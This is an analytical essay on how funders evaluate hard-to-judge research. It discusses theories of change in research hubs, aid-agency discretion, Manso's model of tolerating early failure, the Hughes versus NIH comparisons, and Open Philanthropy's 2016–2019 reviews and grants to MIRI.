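Several hubs tried to handle the variety by nesting their theories of change, with a general theory for the hub and more detailed ones for each country or strand of research. Chapman and colleagues asked whether people found nesting useful, but did not ask whether it made any claim easier to refute. Most interviewees who discussed nesting thought it was a good idea but that hubs lacked the resources to carry it out. One called the result a "disaster", and another called the half-finished attempts a waste of time.

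In principle, nesting should help, because a country theory can be specific enough to be proved wrong, for example "the planning ministry in this country will use our flood maps by 2023". Local researchers drew up one hub's country theories, and they knew which institutions mattered in each country.

Nesting helps only if failures at the lower level count against the general theory. Suppose a hub has a theory for each of six countries, and policy in each country has an independent 30% chance of moving in the predicted direction even if the hub does nothing. The probability that this happens in at least one country is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%, so a hub that reports its best country as proof of its general theory will usually have a success to report. If the hub had predicted at the start that it would succeed in at least four countries, the probability of reaching that by luck would be only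 about 7%. The country theories are the same in both cases, but the advance prediction allows failures in individual countries to count against the general theory.

Revising a theory every year raises a similar problem, because the latest version will tend to match whatever has already happened. A reviewer would need the dated earlier versions to tell whether the revisions improved the theory or only backed away from its earlier claims.

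Chapman and colleagues conclude that when time and money are short, a simple and partly linear diagram may be the best choice. They judge it by whether it helps hundreds of people work toward the same goal, and by that standard they are probably right. But they found that the simple diagrams lacked detail about how each step was supposed to cause the next. Such a diagram is good for communication but little use to evaluators when a project fails, because they can't tell from it which link to examine.

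### What the official evaluations concluded

The fund's official evaluators, led by the consulting firm Itad, judged the hubs more favorably than the hub managers' complaints might suggest. Itad's *Global Challenges Research Fund* (2024), which summarizes a 2021 evaluation, says the hubs were making good progress along their theories of change and had begun to influence policymakers and communities. It also says they had needed more guidance and more time to set up. Individual hubs were learning a great deal, but the program as a whole, much like the agencies in the Nordic study, was not capturing those lessons well.

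"Good progress" along a theory of change is stronger evidence if the theory includes milestones for how far a hub should have got by the time it is assessed. A hub with a thin or half-finished theory had few milestones to miss. Itad also writes that the survival of many partnerships through budget cuts "confirms the value of the network". The partnerships could have collapsed, so their survival is some evidence that the partners valued them. But some researchers worked unpaid to keep partnerships going, newer partnerships suffered the most, and a few in low-income countries ended. None of this is evidence of whether the research helped anyone outside the network.

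The cuts show that hubs can face consequences that have nothing to do with their results. In 2021 the government reduced its aid budget, and some hubs lost up to 70% of their funding for the year. It later restored full funding for the remaining years. Officials set up a formal review of the hubs to inform ministers' decisions, but the initial cut resulted from the smaller aid budget. The loss and return of a hub's funding is therefore almost no evidence of the quality of its work.

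Itad's *Value for Money Assessment* (2025) covers the whole fund, including many smaller awards. The evaluators thought a highly quantitative method would not suit the fund because its intended outcomes were often intangible. They instead used a rubric, a set of written standards scored from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). They found that 89% of the 81 sampled awards were adequate or better, and concluded that the fund's results were good value for the investment.

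A rubric is a reasonable way to judge work whose value can't be measured in money, and projects can score badly on it. Its usefulness depends on what it rewards. Seven of the 14 criteria concern how researchers designed and ran a project, such as its originality, its investment in equal partnerships and its plans for communicating results. Four concern outputs and early outcomes, such as high-quality research that is "positioned for use" and new networks of potential users. The last three compare money raised from other sources with money spent. A project could score well on all 14 even if nobody ever used its research. The evaluators examined actual use separately in case studies, which give more direct evidence of whether the fund achieved its purpose.

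The evaluators also developed the criteria with the fund's own partner organizations, after four years of collecting evidence about the fund. This probably made them fairer to the projects, but it also means that the award winners had never committed to these standards. "Good value" here mostly means that projects did the kinds of things the fund believes lead to impact.

Itad's *Promoting impact in research and innovation* links certain management practices to a higher chance of reporting outputs. Well-managed projects may produce more, or they may just be better at reporting what they produce.

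### When discretion beats tight targets

Interviews can show that people dislike targets, but not that targets make their work worse. To test whether they do, the political scientist Dan Honig assembled a database for *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) of more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies, including the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Each project had a success rating from the agency's own evaluation system. Honig also scored the agencies on how much freedom they gave their field staff, using surveys about how donors work.

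Honig found that ratings tended to fall as countries became less predictable, but fell less for agencies that gave their staff more discretion. Discretion helped most with work that outsiders find hard to verify, such as strengthening a ministry. It offered little advantage for work such as road building, where what headquarters can measure is close to what it wants. Honig also compared British and American projects in Liberia and South Africa. He attributes the advantage of discretion to people on the spot noticing things that forms don't cover, such as whether a minister really intends to carry out a reform. Managers who have to justify themselves with numbers can't easily act on such knowledge.

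This supports the defenders' claim that tight targets can damage complex work. It is also a good example of a falsifiable complexity claim. Honig said where discretion should help and where it shouldn't, rather than arguing that aid is too complex to manage by numbers. His claim would have failed if the ratings had shown the same gap between agencies everywhere, or no gap.

The main threat to Honig's conclusion comes from the ratings. He compared each agency's projects with its other projects because some agencies may rate themselves more generously than others. This corrects for an agency that is equally generous everywhere, but not for one that becomes more generous in unstable countries, where outsiders find it harder to check. If agencies that trust their staff also trust their staff's account of what happened, the ratings would show the pattern he found even if the projects did no better.

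Another problem is that Honig had thousands of projects but only nine agencies, and discretion is a trait of the agency. The nine differ in size, in what they fund and in whom they answer to, any of which could affect how well they cope with instability. Agencies also choose their projects, so one with tight controls might avoid delicate political work in a fragile state, or attempt it only when a powerful government insists. An agency could run a much better test by randomly giving some field offices more freedom.

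Honig's study is also hard to use as an argument against measurement. To show that discretion helps, he needed agencies' ratings of their projects, including projects run by staff with a free hand. His evidence supports giving staff more freedom in how they work, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking their results afterwards.

### What foundations want from evaluation

American foundations face less outside pressure than aid agencies, since they have no voters and few competitors, but they still rated documentation above learning in a 2011 survey reported by the Stanford Social Innovation Review. About 70% of grantmakers said they evaluated the work they funded. Of those, more than 77% considered it "very important" to document activities and outcomes, while 62% said the same about improving their future grantmaking, down from 73% in 2008, and 34% about adding to knowledge in the field.

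PeiYao Chen, who helped manage the survey, took this as evidence that funders were putting accountability first. But at least 39% must have chosen both goals, since 77% chose one and 62% chose the other, and a foundation can document outcomes in order to learn from them. The decline since 2008 is more worrying, although it might partly reflect which foundations answered each time, and the figures are now 15 years old.

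Chen also found that foundations that gave learning at least equal weight were more likely to share their findings and use them to plan. This is encouraging but weak evidence that a focus on learning changes behavior, because the survey relied on self-reports, and people who say they value learning will probably also say they do it.

In *Shifting Mindsets*, Holley and Parkhurst (2019), two evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation, a large American funder, argue that learning and accountability depend on each other. A program officer can't learn to reduce health disparities, they say, without finding out whether her earlier grants reduced any. They would expect grantees doing simpler work to do what they said they would and achieve the intended outcomes. For complex work, they would expect grantees to respond well to changing circumstances and make "meaningful progress" toward those outcomes.

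The foundation also matches its methods to the work. It compares students' academic growth in the schools it funds with growth in schools it doesn't. For 35 grants to community and parent organizers, worth more than $15.9 million, it hired outsiders to follow the work as it developed. This is sensible, but almost any change of plan can look like a good response to circumstances. The phrase "meaningful progress" is also, on its own, as vague as "we shifted the field".

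### Separating the two purposes

Reinertsen and colleagues propose that agencies decide what an evaluation is for before they commission it. If the purpose is accountability, a limited audit and a short public report may be enough. If the purpose is learning, the consultants should act more as facilitators, and the staff's assessment of their own work should count as much as the consultants' assessment. The agency might not publish a report, because publication can make people defensive. They also suggest that the people who have to act on an evaluation could write its recommendations and later be held accountable for carrying them out.

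Sweden has tried giving learning and accountability to different institutions. From 2006 to 2013, a separate government agency evaluated Swedish aid from outside. One official said this let Sida's own evaluators concentrate on learning. They worked more closely with the rest of the organization and experimented with more participatory methods. But once they had no protected budget, money and staff shifted to other tasks, until only one or two people worked on evaluation full time. Sida was going through large cuts and reorganizations in those years, so the separation may not have caused the decline. Still, an internal learning unit can easily lose money and staff if nobody outside expects anything from it. By 2017, after parliament had asked for more evaluation, the unit was back to five or six people.

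Other writers would keep learning and accountability together but change what people must account for. The evaluation consultant Burt Perrin, quoted by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, would hold programs responsible for asking hard questions, taking risks and showing that they used the answers to change what they do. He thinks this may be a harder standard than following procedures. It can be, but like "accountability for learning", it works only if a program can identify a decision that the learning changed.

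The main objection to all these proposals is that learning without consequences is not accountability. An agency that spends public money can't satisfy taxpayers by telling them it had a frank conversation in private. The proposals may also weaken learning, because staff who assess their own work among friends may learn the wrong lesson. *Independence when why and how it matters for evaluation credibility*, a note from the Norwegian aid agency Norad, mentions the argument that evaluations are useful for learning only if they give a truthful and credible account of results. However, *Accountability and learning in development evaluation* (Picciotto, 2018) reports that the scholar Lauren Kogen rejected merging accountability and learning because learning had been marginalized.

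Separating the information used for accountability from the information used for learning may work better than giving the two jobs to separate institutions. An organization could publish its original claim, the date it made the claim and the outcome, so that outsiders could check all three. Its staff could discuss in confidence why things went wrong, since those discussions need the most candor and fear harms them most. A poor result could lead to a shorter grant, a new method or the end of one component instead of an immediate loss of money. Some biomedical funders tolerate early failure but judge the work later.

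If the research director's group keeps its lessons private, it can't also cite "we learned a great deal" as evidence that the grant was worthwhile.

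## Biomedical grants that tolerate early failure

The best quantitative evidence that looser short-term accountability can improve research comes from American biomedicine. Honig had to rely on aid agencies' ratings of their own projects, but citations to biomedical papers are public. Economists have also worked out why a funder might tolerate early failures and which later judgments it still has to make.

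### Manso's model

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a funder and a researcher over two periods, each ending in success or failure. The researcher can use a conventional method with a known success rate, try a new method with an unknown one, or shirk. The funder sees the results but not which option the researcher chose.

Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, in which case it works 80% of the time, or worthless. On a first try it therefore has a 40% chance of working, which is worse than the conventional method. But one success proves that it is good, and one failure cuts its chance next time to about 13%. A researcher who explores tries the new method first, keeps it after a success and returns to the conventional method after a failure. The expected number of successes is:

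- conventional method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00
- exploring: 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

Exploring yields slightly more successes because the first result improves the second choice. But if the funder ends the grant after a first failure, the conventional method becomes the better choice, yielding 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successes, while exploring yields 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In general, if the conventional method works with probability p, and the new one works with probability q after one success, the new method is worth trying when its initial chance of success is at least p − p(q − p)/(1 + q − p). In this example the threshold is about 0.385. In Manso's charts, the new method's chance of success starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.7 after a success. An initial chance of 0.3 is too low, because exploring then yields an average of 0.86 successes over two periods, against 1.00 for the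 conventional method. A researcher who sticks with whichever method the first result favors would need five periods to do better by exploring. Manso's model shows how to motivate exploration, but whether exploration is worthwhile depends on the odds and on how long the researcher has.

The funder also has to decide which results to reward. Since it can't see the method, it has to infer it from the results. In the first example, the four possible sequences have these probabilities:

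| Results | If the researcher explores | If the researcher plays safe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 0.32 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Success, then failure | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Failure, then success | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 |

An early success that doesn't last is about three times as likely to come from playing safe as from exploring. Manso proves that the cheapest contract for exploration pays nothing for an early success in itself and pays for success in the second period, even after an early failure. Two failures also weakly suggest exploring, but a shirker would produce them most often, so the contract pays nothing for a second failure. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the cheapest contract can even include a bonus for the first failure.

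The funder has to commit to these terms beforehand, because a series of short contracts costs more or doesn't work at all. It also has to tell the researcher how the first attempt went. Without that feedback, the researcher wouldn't know when to switch back, and using the new method twice yields only 0.80 successes. The threat of ending support deters shirking but also pushes researchers toward the safe method.

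Ederer and Manso tested part of this in a laboratory. People who were paid for later success and not penalized for early failure explored more and were more likely to discover a new strategy.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same pattern among working scientists. They compared the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

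NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a project that the scientist has described in detail. Azoulay and colleagues say it typically lasts three years, provides limited feedback, and is unforgiving of failure at renewal. Hughes appoints investigators, who can change projects freely, for terms that lasted five years at the time of the study. According to Nintil, a blog that examined the study at length, Hughes renews more than 80% of its investigators and gives the rest two years of funding to wind down.

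Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes scientists, appointed from 1993 to 1995, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. To estimate how much difference the appointment made, they gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the Hughes scientists.

Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", meaning papers cited less, after adjusting for age, than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their papers used newer keywords, their keywords changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

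Azoulay and colleagues take the combination of more hits and more flops as a sign that Hughes scientists took more risks. The flops alone are weak evidence of this, because a scientist who publishes 39% more papers and 35% more flops has about the same share of flops as before. That comparison is rough, since the two figures come from separate estimates. The change in the scientists' keywords is better evidence of risk-taking.

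### What else could explain the gap

The biggest problem is that Hughes chose its scientists carefully. Its judges looked for an independent research program and at least one major paper written without the scientist's mentor, and interviewed candidates in the later stages. Nintil calculates that the Hughes scientists already averaged 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointment. By the end of their careers, the ratio was 2.65. The raw gap widened by only about 16%, so the estimate of 96% depends heavily on the statistical adjustment.

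That adjustment works only if the scientists' measured records include everything relevant that the judges saw. Some prize winners with records as good as the Hughes group's had probably been lucky for a few years, and their results would have declined anyway. The judges may have screened out some people like this by interviewing candidates, or chosen people who were about to do something new.

Hughes also gave more money. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* reports that when Hughes lengthened its first term to seven years in 2018, each new investigator was to receive roughly $8 million. A larger laboratory can produce more hits and more flops even if its scientists are no more willing to take risks. Hughes scientists must also spend 75% of their time on research. Lauer, a former head of NIH's external grants, told Scientific American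 that small federal grants keep scientists constantly raising funds, so some of the benefit of Hughes support may come from having more time for research.

Citations can overstate or understate impact. The fame of a Hughes appointment attracts citations and good students, which can inflate the counts. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, cite evidence that novel papers take longer to become highly cited, so counting too early understates their impact. Azoulay and colleagues chose appointees from the 1990s partly to give citations time to accumulate, but as a result their comparison is dated. Nintil points out that fewer than 10% of R01 grants now run for three years or less, so the gap in length between Hughes and R01 funding is smaller today.

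The study is fairly good evidence that the whole Hughes package helped a small group of exceptional scientists, though probably by less than 96%. It can't show how much of the benefit came from tolerance of failure. Franzoni and Veugelers also consider it unclear whether selection or the terms of the grants explains the difference. Azoulay has said it is uncertain how far the model could scale.

### Later evidence

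Evidence that NIH penalizes risk when it renews grants would support one part of the explanation. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 cycles of R01 and similar grants from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways: how widely the citations of a grant's papers varied, how far the papers displaced earlier work, how far the scientist had moved from previous topics, and how much the topics differed from those of others in the field. On each measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points. This penalty is substantial, since even the safest grants were renewed a little under 50% of the time.

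Scientists faced a similar penalty even when their proposals had signaled the change of topic they later made. Reviewers had approved the risk at the start but still seemed to hold it against the scientists later. Among the grants NIH renewed, riskier ones led to more citations in patents, which suggests that risky work had to meet a higher standard to be renewed. However, this result reversed on one of the four measures once Azoulay and Greenblatt accounted for how productive each grant had already been.

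Risk may not cause the penalty, because risky projects may differ from safe ones in ways the data don't capture. Some of the penalty may also be deserved. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that a failed risky project and a poor idea can look the same afterwards, with no paper, patent or product.

The evidence that better grant terms change what scientists do is weaker. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American professors an imaginary grant of randomly chosen size and length and asked how it would affect their work. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's terms by 15% to 30% moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects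 who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

This counts against the idea that extra years alone explain the Hughes results. But hypothetical funding doesn't test the program's other features, particularly what happens to a scientist whose first project fails. People may also be poor at predicting how they would behave with five years of secure funding.

Franzoni and Veugelers describe a European study that supports a similar conclusion. The European Research Council set out to fund high-risk work, but its grants did not make established winners' research measurably more novel. Younger winners produced more novel work than younger applicants who were turned down, but partly because those turned down moved to safer topics, perhaps to improve their chances next time. The expectation of being judged seems to have changed behavior mostly among people without a grant.

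Academic tenure is a useful comparison because it provides security with fewer conditions. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) tracks American professors before and after tenure. Their work became more novel over time, but a smaller share of their papers became hits. Hughes scientists, who still faced reviews, had more novelty and more hits. That fits Manso's claim that tolerance for early failure needs to be combined with a later reward for success. However, the two groups are very different, and the tenure data show no sharp break at promotion, so professors may simply change as they age.

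A randomized trial would help more than another comparison of this kind. In a 2023 Brookings paper, Azoulay proposed four experiments on how NIH reviewers treat risk.

### What Hughes still judges

Hughes kept accountability but postponed the first judgment and changed the standard. Investigators see the first review as fairly lax, with reviewers more interested in whether they have taken on new and uncertain projects than in what they have achieved. Azoulay and colleagues checked this impression against the data and found that the second review depended much more on performance than the first did. An investigator therefore has about ten years to produce results, but has to show after five that the money went into something ambitious. The renewal rate is lenient, at above 80%, but some investigators lose their support.

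Funding a person also lets a funder end an unpromising project while continuing to support the researcher. Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to start many projects and end the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that scientists won't propose slow, ambitious projects if they expect funders to cut them off. Both points can be right, because the explorer in Manso's model also drops the new method after one failure, and the harm comes from the funder dropping the explorer as well.

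Some of this carries over to research that has no settled measure of success. A funder can commit to a long grant term, promise money for winding down, and use the first review to ask what the group tried and abandoned. Manso notes that a funder with some evidence of what the researcher did should reward those actions as well as results, and give the evidence more weight as it improves. Dated plans and records of dropped projects provide such evidence.

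The later judgment is harder to copy. Manso assumes that everyone can recognize a success, and biomedicine comes close enough to meeting that assumption because it has citations, patents, drugs and prizes. Where people can't agree on what success looks like, the funder can't use results to distinguish a researcher who explored new ideas from one who shirked, and the researcher can't tell when to give up on a method.

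Suppose the assessor in the worked example is equally likely to misjudge a success or a failure. Over two periods, exploring beats playing safe only if the assessor is right at least about 94% of the time. Over five periods, about 72% is enough, even if the researcher acts only on the first verdict. Research that is hard to judge therefore needs more patience, as its defenders say, but it also needs an assessor who is right much more often than chance.

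A funder of such research would have to decide before the term begins who will conduct the second review and how the reviewers will define success. A director who cites Hughes to justify five years with few results would have to accept that review too.

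## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of alignment theory at MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's research is hard to judge, and Open Philanthropy went to unusual lengths to find competent assessors. MIRI argued that outsiders would struggle to judge its work, so an unfavorable review would reveal little. This argument didn't appeal to complexity, but it has the same logical problem as the research director's answer, because if good and bad work would both get a poor review, a poor review is no evidence that the work is bad.

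MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. It works on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Its Agent Foundations agenda sought a basic theory of good reasoning, because MIRI doubted that anyone could make a very capable AI system safe without understanding how it reasons. One problem on the agenda was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth is already settled by logic. Standard probability theory gives the statement "the 10^100th digit of pi is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, since the answer follows from the definition of pi. But nobody can compute that digit, so a sensible reasoner would say about 1/10, and MIRI wanted a general theory of how to assign such probabilities. The agenda is speculative alignment work, because its value depends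 on conditions that do not yet exist.

### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four AI researchers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, served as technical advisors. Two advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and one graduate student). It asked the academics about novelty, difficulty and technical quality, and the advisors mainly about whether the work would help make AI safe. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisors and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

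Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

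The comparison with a student covers only part of MIRI's output. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that leaned toward newer staff, and it avoided older work because Christiano might have collaborated on it. Still, even twice the reviewed output would have been modest for the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015.

Open Philanthropy was unsure how much to give MIRI, writing that someone could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It gave something partly because few people were qualified to assess MIRI and because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem years before most others. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

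### The advance prediction

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict them. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI replied that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more back-and-forth than they had time for. It added that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

Suppose the chance of an unfavorable review is 0.85 if MIRI has made substantial progress and 0.95 if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.89, so a funder who is initially 30% confident that MIRI has made progress should fall only to about 28% after an unfavorable review. If the reviewers are better judges, and the two chances are 0.40 and 0.90, the funder's confidence should fall to 16%. So if MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy's expensive review should hardly have lowered its confidence in MIRI's progress.

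A good review, by contrast, would raise the funder's confidence from 30% to 56%, because on MIRI's pessimistic numbers a reviewer is three times as likely to be impressed if there has been progress (0.15 against 0.05). So anyone who says that reviewers are hard to impress is also implying that praise from reviewers is substantial evidence of progress.

MIRI's prediction may have been correct and sincere, but an organization with no results to show would also have good reason to make it, so it matters whether anyone could check it.

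### What Soares predicted and what reviewers wrote

The first half of the prediction, that reviewers would be unimpressed, could be checked. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had sent Beckstead probabilities for each paper, which he published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). Open Philanthropy published the reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The table compares Soares's probabilities with the outside reviewers' reviews.

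| Paper | "Good" | "Meh" | "Bad" | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | An "important milestone", and very well written |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found gaps in the proofs, and the other said it added very little |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Reviews unpublished, but "very mixed" according to Open Philanthropy |

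MIRI (2016) said in announcing the grant that the reviews were mostly in line with Soares's low-confidence predictions. That is a little generous. A fair reading of the five published outside reviews is one "good", two "meh" and two "bad". Soares's probabilities for those verdicts multiply to 0.0044. Giving each verdict a one-third chance would have scored 0.0041, about the same. Five reviews are too few to say much about his skill as a forecaster.

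Some of his specific predictions were more accurate. He expected reviewers to complain that the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper ignored obvious simplifications from the field of online learning, and they did. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the paper's result incorrect. One reviewer wrote that errors in the proofs left the result unestablished, but suspected the proofs could be fixed. Soares agreed that the argument was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

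He was most wrong about the first paper, which concerned software that has to check proofs about new versions of itself. The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. So an outsider could be impressed by MIRI's work without a long conversation, at least when it resembled work in an established field. But the reviewer was praising the paper's technical quality, and both advisors who reviewed it doubted that the problem it addressed would matter for real AI systems.

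The review is uninformative if the second half of the prediction is right, that reviewers would be unimpressed *whether or not* MIRI had made progress. Soares's figures can't confirm this. He believed that MIRI had made progress, so his figures are roughly the chances of each verdict if it had. He didn't give the chances if it hadn't, such as how often the same reviewers would say "good" about work that MIRI itself considered a dead end, and a likelihood ratio requires both.

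His numbers for the advisors also fit the prediction poorly. He gave a 45% chance that they would rate "Inductive Coherence" as "good" progress on MIRI's own terms, and 50% for the HOL paper. If the advisors would call worthless work "good" only 10% of the time, a lower rating would be weak but useful evidence against the work, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. In the published reviews, one advisor called the HOL paper a "meaningful step forward", while others thought the remaining two papers did little to address the problems that motivated them.

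### Could anyone outside MIRI judge the work?

The reviews partly support MIRI's claim that its work was hard to judge. The advisor who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result. The one who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" wasn't sure what obstacle to safe AI MIRI had in mind. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. We would expect this if the work took years to understand, but people are also more likely to spend years on a topic they find promising.

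Dewey's 100 hours are harder to explain away. Commenting on a MIRI fundraising post that autumn, Gregory Lewis noted that Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and he could hardly imagine a fairer hearing. If even they had failed to understand, he wrote, MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing very good research.

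Soares replied that the gap with Dewey had surprised him too, and he took much of the blame. Dewey had asked which specific failures in an AI system each theory would prevent, and Soares had tried to answer even though MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote a summary that showed they had misunderstood each other on many points. This account is believable. Soares also expected that better communication would persuade Open Philanthropy's staff that the work was important, a prediction outsiders could check.

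Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had made a more radical argument before the reviews. He wrote that techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, so that a reviewer will think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Where MIRI's solutions look hard, he wrote, its researchers are "flailing around" in a subject they don't yet understand. Some important ideas do look obvious afterwards, but so do trivial ones. On his account, whether reviewers find a result easy or impressive doesn't show how good it is, so technical reviews can't help a funder much.

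Yudkowsky did mention an observable effect. He thought most of the benefit came from stating open problems clearly enough that more people, especially future graduate students, would see them and start working on them. MIRI could have named some of these problems and predicted how many researchers outside its circle would be working on them by a certain date.

### Better evidence MIRI could have offered

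Beckstead had invited MIRI to propose a different test, saying he would welcome an answer like "This whole review exercise sounds like a waste of time to me", followed by what he should do instead. Soares's published reply gives probabilities and describes what would surprise him, but doesn't propose an alternative. Open Philanthropy wrote that it hadn't seen a compelling alternative either, other than long conversations with MIRI and other researchers.

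MIRI could have given the advisors a control by mixing its own papers with results on similar topics that it considered unimportant, removing the names, and letting the advisors question someone who understood the whole set. If the advisors rated both groups about the same, MIRI would have been right that their opinions were uninformative. If they preferred MIRI's papers, that would have been good evidence of the papers' quality. Collecting the advisors' ratings before and after twenty hours of discussion would also have tested the claim that back-and-forth changes minds.

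Choosing other papers would have been simpler. MIRI had also submitted a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns how agents can learn to predict each other, and Soares gave at least a 40% chance that outsiders would rate it "good". Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria. Lewis said he would have sent whichever papers looked best by academic standards. Soares blamed a miscommunication: he had meant that the chosen papers were weak evidence about MIRI's work, but he thought Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that the outside reviews of those papers would be weak evidence.

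The best evidence already existed, but most of the reviewers couldn't see it. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between statements. "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. Soares considered neither result very interesting alone. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest way of doing either ruled out the other. According to MIRI, this led directly to logical induction, a single method that does both.

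Logical induction was the fifth result in the review. It was still unpublished and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. One of the outside reviewers, who hadn't seen it, wrote that "Asymptotic Convergence" would not lead to significant future work, but by MIRI's account "Asymptotic Convergence" had already led to logical induction. If MIRI had been willing to show the outside reviewers how the papers fitted together, they could have judged the line of research as well as the individual papers.

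Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would eventually become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving or failing to solve its chosen problems. That is a reasonable test if someone lists the problems and sets dates. MIRI's fundraising post included one very ambitious goal with a date, a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that stands outside the world it acts on, and a naturalized version would be part of that world.

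### A larger grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance it would renew its grant to MIRI after a year, but warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To pass, MIRI would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of its theory, impressive results from a newer agenda on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". The last condition is broad enough that MIRI could have met it in many ways.

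The reassessment was never decisive, because in October 2017, about a year after the first grant, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was close to the amount it had declined to give in 2016. One main reason it gave was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. The other was that it had made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

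Only the first reason concerns the quality of MIRI's work. MIRI had said that reviewers were hard to impress, so praise from a well-qualified one was some evidence of that quality, but how much depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. With the pessimistic numbers above, if ten people had independently read the work and at least one was impressed, confidence should rise only to about 46% instead of 56%. Open Philanthropy said that it had previously found nobody comparably qualified who was comparably excited, but it didn't say how many comparably qualified people had looked at the work.

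The review also addressed technical quality more than relevance. Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical of the value of MIRI's research, but that the claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" now seemed much better supported. This is an ordinary justification for hits-based giving, and it may have been correct, but it is nearly impossible to refute from one grant because a project that fails may still have had a nontrivial chance of success.

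Lewis bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favorable, and lost. He took some comfort in thinking that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. But the bet was about a funder's opinion, which is only indirect evidence about the research.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. It saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. A funder doesn't need new evidence to renew a grant it still favors, but Open Philanthropy had suggested in its 2016 warning that MIRI would need a stronger case by about this time, and its stated reasons for the 2019 grant don't include one.

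### MIRI's own verdicts

By then, MIRI had shifted its main effort away from the research Open Philanthropy had reviewed. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the training method behind deep learning. It kept most of this work private by default. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, and outsiders had little way to check either statement.

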